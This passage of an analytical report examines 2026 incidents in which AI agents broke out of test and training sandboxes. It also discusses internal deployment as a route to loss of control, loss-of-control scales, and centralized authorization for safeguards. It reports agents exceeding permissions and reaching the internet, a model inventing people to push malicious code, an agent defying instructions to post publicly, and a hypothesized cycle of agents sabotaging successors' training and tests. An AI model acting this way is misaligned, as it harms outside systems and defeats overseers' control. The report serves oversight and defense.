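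What happened at Irregular may not have been a "misconfiguration". A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the sandboxes had internet access on purpose, to make the tests realistic, and that the companies hadn't agreed on the procedures and safeguards for such tests (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). If so, Irregular's engineers could have confirmed that their settings were as intended and still left their clients' models exposed, so a baseline helps only if both companies have agreed to it.

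### The UK AI Security Institute's open-internet test

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to measure what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of the runs.

Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then invented several people who urged the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real harm, but it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

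The other two actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In total, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 involved such actions. The difference between the models is less clear than it looks, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could lead to others.

In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the intended scope. In others, the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Broken tasks therefore probably make this behavior more likely, but fixing them all wouldn't eliminate it.

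The unauthorized activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, when a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff shut everything down within an hour. A monitor on the exercise itself could have caught the behavior sooner, but AISI did not have one.

### Exemptions, gaps and misconfigurations in each case

The organizations' accounts suggest the following classification. No organization has published records of its decisions, so classifying a case as an exemption relies on the organization's statement that it acted deliberately.

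| Case | Exemption | Coverage gap | Misconfiguration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Cyber classifiers off | Chain-of-thought monitors not extended to these tests | None disclosed in the sandbox's network limits |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Classifiers and misuse monitoring off | No real-time monitoring of the tests | Internet connection open |
| Meta's test with Irregular | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Internet connection open |
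| AISI | Classifiers off and internet access allowed | No monitor built for the exercise | Some task prompts |

It is unclear whether OpenAI left out its production prompt and auto-review as a deliberate exemption or because of a gap in coverage. In July, OpenAI described leaving off its newer deployment safeguards as intentional. In August, it wrote that it had not extended its production safeguards to all internal evaluations, which sounds more like a gap.

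The shared Artifactory credential doesn't fit any of the columns. OpenAI had chosen that arrangement, so a check for drift would not have flagged it. The baseline itself was bad, and applying the principle of least privilege would have ruled it out.

AISI's exemption allowing internet access was out of date. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

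Every organization that described its safeguards had exempted its tests from the cyber classifiers, and each had a good reason. The exemptions became dangerous because the remaining protections were weaker than the testers thought. Anthropic thought its tests had no internet connection, OpenAI thought Artifactory was safe to expose, and AISI thought its models would use the internet only to download tools.

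### OpenAI's second training pause

After these discoveries, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had temporarily stopped some advanced training. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its research environments and tested them against attacks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

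Another incident occurred on September 20, when an internal research model was doing a search task in a training run that was supposed to use an offline copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups, which computers use to find internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot service.

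OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. An automatic system should then have shut down the run, but it failed, and the model continued for another two and a half hours, as reported in Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The detection is better evidence that the monitors work than OpenAI's replay of the July incident, because nobody could have tuned them to this case in advance.

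OpenAI had applied safeguards to the training run. Its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection was of limited use while the run kept going. The filtering gap looks like a misconfiguration, though OpenAI's description also fits a design flaw. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, observed that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

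OpenAI stopped the affected run and, within a week, paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. For example, agents had found developer keys for Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as new problems emerged.

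## Internal deployment as a route to loss of control

The 2026 incidents happened during tests and training, which people outside the organizations involved can't normally observe. Some researchers had already argued that an AI company's own use of its models could be more dangerous than its public products. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this argument in January 2025. Three months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, presented it at length.

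Both were worried about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people can't readily stop or correct it. With the evidence that has accumulated since, the argument has five premises:

1. AI companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else can.
2. They often run these models with fewer safeguards than their public products have.
3. They give the models more privilege, including access to code, computing power and other models.
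4. The models sometimes act against their instructions.
5. The resulting errors can go unseen or pass into later models.

The conclusion that internal deployment needs at least as strong protection as public release is too broad as worded. The evidence is much better for some of its premises than for others.

### Early access to the strongest models

A company has to build a model before it can release it, and the risk in the meantime depends on how the company uses the model. METR objected to safety policies that concentrate on testing a model just before release. That approach suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars. A powerful model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company, because an employee may misuse it, a thief may copy its weights, or the model itself may pursue a goal that nobody intended. Testing the model after months of internal use is too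 late to prevent these harms during that time.

Model weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. A company can withdraw a model from its API to end misuse there, but stopping a training run doesn't protect the weights it has already produced.

Stix and colleagues expected the gap between internal and public models to widen. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest labor, so a company that automated their work could pull further and further ahead of its competitors. It would then have a reason to keep its best models to itself, and some models might never be used outside the company.

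OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the hacking in July, fits that description because OpenAI never planned to release it. But companies still release strong models, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The premise therefore holds as a claim about timing, though outsiders can rarely tell how far ahead the internal models are.

### Missing safeguards

Kwon and Casper think internal systems often have fewer safeguards, but this was hard to check when researchers first raised the issue. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called it plausible that companies used their internal models with little scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but said there was no public evidence either way.

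*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, examines the first three sets of incidents to become public in the summer of 2026, which involved OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It reports that in all three, some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the models had some route to the internet.

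These incidents aren't a fair sample of internal use. Hacking tests normally run without cyber classifiers, so any incident in one will probably involve missing classifiers, even if their absence didn't cause it. A better test would run the same exercise with and without each safeguard. OpenAI's later experiment with its production prompt and harness comes closest to this, and it found a large reduction in attempts to attack outside systems.

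The second premise was clearly true of several companies' tests in mid-2026, but it describes everyday staff use much less well, at least at OpenAI, the one company that has described its practice in detail. OpenAI says it runs the same misuse classifiers on its internal models as on its public ones, and it monitors nearly all of its internal coding.

### Privilege and the number of agents

Internal models can often read private code and start training runs. Kwon and Casper point out that these models may also be able to call on other AI systems, with one model choosing which others to use under little human oversight. An employee with the right permissions could direct such a system toward harmful goals, on purpose or by writing a bad prompt.

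Companies have begun to publish figures on how much work they give to these agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), another Apollo paper, collects many of these figures. "Handoff" is the paper's term for the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents, first the work itself, then its review, and finally the decisions about what to do next.

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when agents do most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Anthropic also reports that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any category the company has measured.

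OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* put the figure at 3.1 for mid-August.

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this ratio measures how long agents run, converted into eight-hour days, and doesn't count discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that runs all night and fails raises the ratio as much as one that succeeds, so the ratio doesn't show that agents now do most of the useful research.

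AI agents' success rates vary widely between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did much better at checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Udinmwen also reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents.

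Every agent needs some access to do its job, so these figures are relevant to privilege even though they don't measure it directly. An agent could, after all, work for a thousand hours inside a locked sandbox. But with 30,000 agents running at once, even a small share with too much access could be a large number. If one in 1,000 had a credential it didn't need, there would be 30 such agents at any moment.

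Companies can change this premise more easily than the others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a third Apollo report, recommends first asking whether an agent's task requires a given resource, then working out everything else the agent could do with it. A company that did this well would reduce the danger from a misbehaving model even without learning more about how to make models behave.

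### Actions against instructions

Good evidence supports the fourth premise. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a study of agents inside four AI companies. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the task or appear to have completed it. METR rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and what it did to avoid detection.

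METR drew these cases from companies' published and private reports and from cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behavior, which makes the finding more convincing. The incidents show that agents misbehave, but not how often. To know that, we would also need the number of runs without misbehavior. Anthropic had that number when it reviewed its own tests and found very few bad runs, but it looked only for a severe kind of misbehavior.

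The problem also occurs outside exercises that ask a model to hack something. IST describes an internal OpenAI agent that was explicitly told to post its results only to Slack. The agent spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could propose a code change publicly on GitHub.

Defenders of the companies can reasonably reply that the models were pursuing their assigned tasks. IST agrees that the agents in the summer's incidents were trying to complete their tasks, or to appear to, and had no broader aim. METR likewise knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

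A model with lasting goals of its own would have a reason to hide for months and resist correction, whereas one trying only to finish an exercise has little reason to do either once the exercise is over. The owner of a hacked server is harmed in both cases. In July, hundreds of agents attacked another company because they were trying to understand how a test was scored.

Anthropic describes its own three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is also partly right, since somebody had left an internet connection open, and it supports the argument for strong internal protection. Stix and colleagues say that loss of control could begin with a malfunction as well as with a misaligned model, and a staff error can be just as dangerous as either. Anthropic's description does count against the idea that these models had secret plans.

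### Errors that go unseen

People now read very little of what internal agents do. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that only 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding sessions went to a person for review. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of these. These figures imply that the platform produces roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people review one in every one to two million.

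These numbers are less worrying than they sound, because software has already scanned the other transcripts and most of them presumably record legitimate work. A more useful figure would be the share of serious problems that both software and people miss. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this by deliberately planting flaws, as US airports do when they add images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray displays.

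The July intrusion is more direct evidence that errors can go unnoticed. Hugging Face had locked the agents out and publicly disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

### Errors that pass into later models

Misalignment can also pass from one model to the next. Pistillo and colleagues outline a "misalignment cycle" in which a company unknowingly gives a misaligned agent a part in developing the next model. The agent would interfere with the training data or rewards, or with the tests that should reveal a problem. The new model would inherit the misalignment, pass its tests, and take over the same work with greater ability. It would then do the same to its own successor.

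Some of the conditions for loss of control through internal deployment already exist. AI agents help produce training data and run evaluations. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, so a misaligned successor model might well pass these tests.

Nobody has observed the whole cycle, and the paper labels its diagram "illustrative". The first agent would have to care what its successor was like, but the task-driven behavior of agents in 2026 doesn't suggest that they do. It would also have to interfere unnoticed, and the effect would have to survive all the later training. METR found that agents were noticeably weaker at strategic judgment and stealth than at engineering.

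Inheritance alone wouldn't make the problem grow. If each flawed model had an 80% chance of passing its flaw to the next, the chance of the original flaw being passed on five times would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. For misalignment to compound as Pistillo and colleagues fear, each generation would have to make the flaw worse, or add new ones, faster than training and testing removed them. That could happen if agents also weakened the tests, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

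There is much better evidence for a simpler version, in which an error passes into a model without anyone intending it. Anthropic accidentally trained on chains of thought, and its experiment with flawed training environments showed that such environments can teach a model to try to escape its sandbox. OpenAI traced some of the behavior behind the July attack to rewards it had given during training. Public products can't do this damage so directly, because they don't have access to the systems that build their successors. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment.

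Delegating decisions to agents would make both versions more dangerous, because an agent could then approve a training run or release a model without a person's agreement. So far, agents have taken over less of the decision-making than of other work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

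Pistillo and colleagues write that companies expect to have no people in the loop between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI has published a more modest goal of having an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028.

Supervision can become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favor one option chose that option 86% of the time. It would help to know how often they would have chosen it anyway. Still, the result gives companies a reason to say which decisions they will always reserve for people, and to check that those people sometimes disagree with the agents.

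### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of these questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed the companies as a whole rather than individual products, so it could look at models that might never be released.

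METR asked whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Means is what the agents can do, motive is whether they might attempt something harmful, and opportunity is whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR tested the agents' capabilities with several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on METR's report, describes the agents as working autonomously and with broad permissions on the research and infrastructure used to develop the next generation of models.

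METR concluded that AI agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust. In its later summary, METR explained that the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The events of July mostly fit this judgment. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they weren't a rogue deployment in METR's sense, although they organized themselves in ways nobody had approved and took administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI succeeded in stopping them once it tried. But METR's more reassuring finding applies when the company is investigating and treats the matter as urgent. On June 27, OpenAI's staff correctly traced suspicious activity to a test and let the test continue.

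The assessment also describes models from early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, so the reassuring part of its conclusion is the most likely to be out of date. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

METR discloses several limits of the study. A company could have withdrawn without outsiders knowing at any point before it approved the release of its private information. Companies could also redact or anonymize private details, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

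However, the companies did not have the right to approve the final report, unlike in some earlier METR evaluations. METR stands by its conclusions. The limits probably matter more for someone trying to work out which company is safest, a question the report was not meant to answer.

### Apollo's three degrees of loss of control

People who say that AI companies lost control of their models in 2026 may mean very different things. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". An agent that cheats on a test could meet the first definition, read literally, but would fall far short of the second.

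Stix and colleagues tried to sort out the confusion by looking at what researchers actually describe. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then proposed three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, though perhaps at great cost.
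- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Deviations are separated from bounded loss of control by a threshold of about $1.4 billion in damage. The threshold comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more. Of the 12 loss-of-control scenarios, eight were bounded and four were strict. Even the least damaging would cost about $30 billion, so Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control.

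By this measure, the 2026 incidents look like deviations. Several were serious breaches for the organizations concerned, but nothing disclosed so far suggests losses near $1.4 billion.

Pistillo and colleagues nevertheless call them the first real-world cases of bounded loss of control. They define the category as events that "could" significantly affect national security, so they may be counting potential damage. Administrator access to a company that hosts AI models for much of the industry could certainly have led to something worse. But almost any serious breach could have been worse, and a scale that counted potential damage would class very few incidents as deviations. The 2025 threshold seems the better guide. Pistillo and colleagues also say that all the incidents originated in internal deployment, which is a loose use of the term, since Anthropic's and Meta's took place in a contractor's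 test environments.

The July case exposes a weakness in the scale. It is meant to measure both severity and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. The scale therefore has no obvious place for an event that does little damage but is hard to stop. OpenAI's agents did limited damage, but they soon got around the company's repair, and in September a run continued for hours after a monitor had flagged it. These events are clearly deviations if judged on severity alone, but their persistence puts them closer to the boundary of that category.

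### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale

IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven indicators, including deception, manipulation, self-preserving behavior and acquiring resources without authorization. IST's scale bases the warning level on where and how consistently these indicators appear, not on how much damage has occurred.

| Level | What observers see |
| --- | --- |
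| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs at scale |

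In August, IST placed the incidents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute at Level 2. The behavior had moved from tests to real systems, and in each case the models had acquired resources without authorization.

The case for Level 3 has grown stronger since then. IST was writing before Google's three cases and OpenAI's activity on US government websites became public, and a pattern across four developers no longer looks isolated. One incident also meets part of the description of Level 4. In the UK institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 invented people to push malicious code into an open-source project, and IST counted three indicators in that case. But the institute found no evidence of actual harm, and the scale has no rule for whether an incident must meet every condition for a level or only one.

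The two scales are compatible because a year of small incidents can be a serious warning. Stix and colleagues suggest that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine".

### Objections to equal protection

Public products have more users and more attackers than internal ones, and the developer doesn't know most of those users. METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using an API for hacking. Failures of public products have also done more documented damage so far. No known internal incident of 2026 hurt as many people as Grok's image editing.

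A company has fewer internal users than public ones, and it can train, identify and dismiss them. This is a good reason to trust an engineer with a model that refuses less, but it has little bearing on what an agent does overnight with the engineer's credentials. Training staff doesn't eliminate deliberate misuse either, and METR worried that a few employees might use a very powerful model for their own ends.

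Strict limits could also delay safety work. OpenAI argues that automated research could help solve alignment and build defenses against dangerous AI agents. Human approval already slows work considerably. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Without any waiting, the same session would take a fifth of the time. Removing approvals might save less than that, since people may be at lunch or asleep for some of the idle time, but the potential saving explains why a company in a race would want fewer of them.

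These objections apply more to some kinds of danger than to others, so a single comparison between internal and public protection doesn't work very well.

| Danger | Where exposure is greater | What this implies for internal use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strangers misusing the model | Public products | Lighter screening is reasonable for identified staff |
| Theft of the weights | Inside the company, from training onward | Strong security before any release |
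| Misuse by employees | Inside the company | Restricted access and records of use |
| The model exceeding its authority | Wherever it has the most privilege, often inside | Protection at least as strong as in public products |
| Faults passing into later models | Inside the company | Controls that public products don't need |

The first four premises support a strong conclusion about the model's own actions, provided that the second applies mainly to tests and training. The fifth is well supported for unseen and accidental errors, but the deliberate misalignment cycle remains a hypothesis. The conclusion doesn't depend on that cycle or on models having hidden goals, because several companies found in 2026 that a persistent model with too much access and one wrong setting is dangerous without them.

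Real but limited harm is a reason for precaution, but it doesn't establish that a catastrophe is likely. Precaution also doesn't require companies to copy every public safeguard. A classifier that blocks discussion of hacking would constantly hinder a security researcher, while narrow permissions and a well-isolated sandbox would contain the model better and interfere with little of the researcher's work.

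## Deciding centrally which models run with which safeguards

A sandbox protects other systems only if every risky run takes place inside it. On most AI surfaces, the team that runs the surface also sets its safeguards, so the company depends on each team to set them correctly every time. With centralized authorization, one service or policy instead determines who may run which model and under what conditions, and every system that runs models enforces that decision. The method is old and works well for controlling access to ordinary files, but AI companies have published very little about using it for safeguards.

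### Checking every request

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of complete mediation, which is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The principle applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request. The paper also advises caution about programs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because they may keep granting access after someone has withdrawn permission.

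Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system usually blocks someone who should get in, and that person complains. If a system permits everything except a list of forbidden cases, a mistake lets the wrong person in, and normal use may never reveal it. A deployment that runs models without a classifier unless someone remembers to connect one has the same weakness.

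Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security work while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". One likely reason is that a company can apply least privilege one account at a time, whereas complete mediation requires it to find every route to a resource, including forgotten ones.

Modern designs split the checking between two components. In NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a policy decision point judges each request, and a policy enforcement point opens, watches and closes the connection. NIST compares this arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and then move freely among the gates. An enforcement point can't apply rules beyond its own position, so NIST recommends placing it as close as possible to whatever it protects. Checking an AI agent at each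 tool call, rather than only once at the start of a ten-hour run, is like putting a guard at every gate instead of relying on the checkpoint.

The standards body OASIS publishes XACML, a language for writing access policies that many systems can share. OASIS says such a language is needed because when staff configure each enforcement point separately, changing the policy becomes expensive and unreliable, and it is "virtually impossible to obtain a consolidated view of the safeguards in effect".

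### Google's Zanzibar

Google built a central service called Zanzibar to handle permissions for products including Drive, Photos and YouTube (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, *Zanzibar*, 2019). Each permission is a short record that a user has a particular relation to an object, such as being an editor of a document. Records can refer to groups, and groups can contain other groups. When someone opens a document, Drive queries Zanzibar to check whether that person has the right relation to it, then shows or withholds the document.

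Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar held more than 2 trillion of these records and answered over 10 million requests per second, using more than 10,000 servers. During a sample week, even at the slowest times, half of ordinary checks took no more than about 3 milliseconds, 95% no more than 11, and 99.9% no more than 93. Availability stayed above 99.999% for three years, which allows less than two minutes of worldwide downtime per quarter. This measure allows for slow responses, since an ordinary request counted as answered if the response arrived within five seconds.

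These figures suggest that speed is a weak reason not to check AI agents often. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic had at work in August 2026 needed a permission check every second, the load would be less than 1% of the 4.2 million checks per second that Zanzibar handled at its peak. An 11-millisecond check is also short compared with the time a large model usually takes to write its next step.

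Outdated permissions were a harder problem for Google. Zanzibar keeps copies of its records in more than 30 places, and a change takes time to reach them all. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add something confidential. A server with an old copy of the list could show Bob the new text. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

Consulting the latest records worldwide for every check would solve the problem, but it would be slow. Instead, when someone changes a document, Zanzibar issues a token, called a zookie, that contains a timestamp. The application stores the token with the new version and sends it with later checks. Zanzibar must then use permissions at least as recent as the timestamp, so most checks can still use a nearby copy of the permissions.

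An AI company could face the same problem. It might end a contractor's exemption from classifiers at 10:00 and put a more capable model on the same test service at 10:01. A server still using the permissions from 9:59 would let the contractor run the new model without classifiers. Attaching a timestamp to each model version would prevent this, but it wouldn't prompt anyone to reconsider a still-valid exemption written for a weaker model, such as the UK AI Security Institute's permission for internet access.

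### Authorizing a model run

Zanzibar mostly needs to know how a person is related to a file. A decision about an AI run also depends on facts that change from hour to hour, such as whether a monitor is working. NIST's design allows for this by including the current state of the requesting system among the inputs. Applied to AI, the process could go as follows:

1. A program that wants to run a model sends a request stating the user or agent, the model version, the purpose, the tools and the network access.
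2. The decision service looks up the relevant approvals, the state of the sandbox and the state of the monitor. It gets these facts from other systems, because the requester could be mistaken or lying.
3. The service compares the request with the policy. If any rule forbids the run, the answer is no, even if another rule allows it. XACML calls this "deny-overrides".
4. The service returns either a refusal or a permit with a list of safeguards that must be on.
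5. The enforcement point starts the run only if it can turn on everything in the list, and it records what it did.

Some invented requests show how the answers might differ.

| Request | Answer | Safeguards that must be on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer chats with a public model, without tools | Allow | Input and output classifiers, logs |
| An engineer's agent fixes one program, without internet access | Allow | Access to that program's code only, session monitor |
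| The same agent asks to read the model's weights | Deny | None |
| An evaluator tests hacking ability with the classifiers off | Allow under an exemption | Verified sandbox, monitor that can stop the run |

In XACML, an "obligation" is a requirement attached to a permit. The standard, as quoted in the OASIS mailing list's *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, says an enforcement point must deny access unless it understands the obligations and can carry them out. Anthropic's human-review requirement for looser cyber classifiers has a similar effect on Amazon Bedrock, which can't yet meet it.

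Another message on the OASIS mailing list points out that the decision point cannot detect when an enforcement point was unable to meet an obligation. A company's decision log could therefore show that the decision point permitted every run on condition that a monitor was on, even though a faulty enforcement point was starting runs without one. The company needs a separate record of which safeguards started.

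### A cyber evaluation without classifiers

Suppose an evaluator wants to spend two weeks measuring a new model's hacking ability. The classifiers would ruin the measurement, so the policy allows the evaluator to switch them off as long as four conditions hold.

| Condition | Evidence the service requires |
| --- | --- |
| The sandbox is verified | A test program inside it recently tried to reach outside addresses and failed |
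| Monitoring is on | The monitor responded within the last minute and has the power to stop the run |
| A named person approved it | Someone other than the evaluator signed an approval for this model version and purpose |
| The exemption is current | Its end date has not passed |

The approval follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because no single accident or deception is enough to open it.

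The service then issues a ten-minute permit and renews it while all four conditions hold. Suppose a network engineer accidentally opens a route to the internet on the third day. The next sandbox test fails, the service stops renewing the permit, and the gateway (the server that passes requests to the model) starts rejecting the agent's calls within ten minutes of the failed test.

A permit that expires by itself has an advantage over a stop command because it doesn't depend on a message getting through. In OpenAI's September 2026 incident, the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for hours after the alert. With short permits, the run would have needed a renewal, which the alert could have blocked. However, the software that stops a run when its permit expires could also fail.

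Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that revoking permission during use may badly disrupt someone's work, but that letting them finish may be unsafe. The decision to stop a hacking test is fairly easy, because an evaluator can repeat a few lost hours of work. A large training run would need time to save its weights before it was stopped.

Much of this is close to what Anthropic now asks of its outside testers. It asks them to limit the sandbox's outside connections, by default, to the model's own API and to keep the API keys outside the sandbox. For its internal tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects aggressive attempts to probe or escape the environment. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic hasn't described a service that stops the model from running when one of these measures is missing.

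Such a service could work even when the sandbox belongs to a contractor. If the contractor's agents call a model on the AI company's servers, the company can refuse the calls at its own gateway until it receives evidence that the sandbox is closed.

The incidents of summer 2026 give a rough test of these four conditions, though an easy one because the conditions were chosen with the incidents in mind. In Anthropic's three cases, a connection test from inside the sandbox would have found the open internet link. At the UK institute, the internet access was deliberate, but the policy would have blocked the run because the exercise had no monitor of its own. OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed, because the company had tested it and didn't know about the flaw its agents later found, but the policy would also have blocked that run because OpenAI's monitors weren't running.

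### Storm-0558 and the consumer key

A 2023 intrusion at Microsoft shows what can go wrong when services share permissions but check them differently. The attackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and several sources link to China, got into mailboxes at 22 organizations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, counts over 500 people affected, including the US commerce secretary. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

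After someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system gives them a digitally signed token. The mail system checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Microsoft used separate signing keys for consumer accounts and for business and government accounts. Storm-0558 had obtained a consumer key, so it could forge tokens, but these should have opened only consumer mail.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why they also opened government mail. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing information about both sets of keys in one place, to help developers whose applications served both kinds of customer. It gave developers a library that checked whether a signature was genuine, but not its scope, meaning whether the key was allowed to sign for that kind of account. Developers had to add the scope check to each application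 themselves. Microsoft's mail developers adopted the common source of keys in 2022, wrongly assumed that the library did all the checking, and left out the scope check.

With the stolen key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could get into essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft had centralized the list of keys but left each application to decide what a key could be used for. This partial centralization was arguably more dangerous than none, because applications now received both sets of keys from a source they trusted. Microsoft has since updated the library to check a key's scope automatically.

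AI permissions could fail in the same way. Suppose an evaluator's token exempts them from the cyber classifiers on one model until Friday. The evaluation service checks all of these limits, but the staff coding tool checks only that the signature is genuine and that the token mentions an exemption. The evaluator, or an agent holding the token, could then run any model in the coding tool without any classifiers, even after Friday. To prevent this, both tools should send the token to a shared service that decides what it permits, or at least use the same code to check every limit.

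The key, created in 2016, was also still active after March 2021, when Microsoft had meant to retire it. The business system replaced its keys automatically, but staff replaced the consumer keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped those replacements in 2021 after the manual process led to a major outage. It had no alarm for old keys that were still active. Microsoft had dropped a protection because it was disruptive to operate, and the same could easily happen to an authorization service that often blocks legitimate work.

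Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In March 2024, it added that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticized Microsoft for taking months to correct the statement publicly.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using an alert it had written itself and a type of log available only with a more expensive license. A system that checks only signatures can't distinguish a forged token with a valid signature from a real one. An AI company that issued permits centrally would therefore need to compare the permits in use with its record of those it had issued. Otherwise, anyone who stole its signing key could grant any exemption they liked.

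### Ways around the gateway

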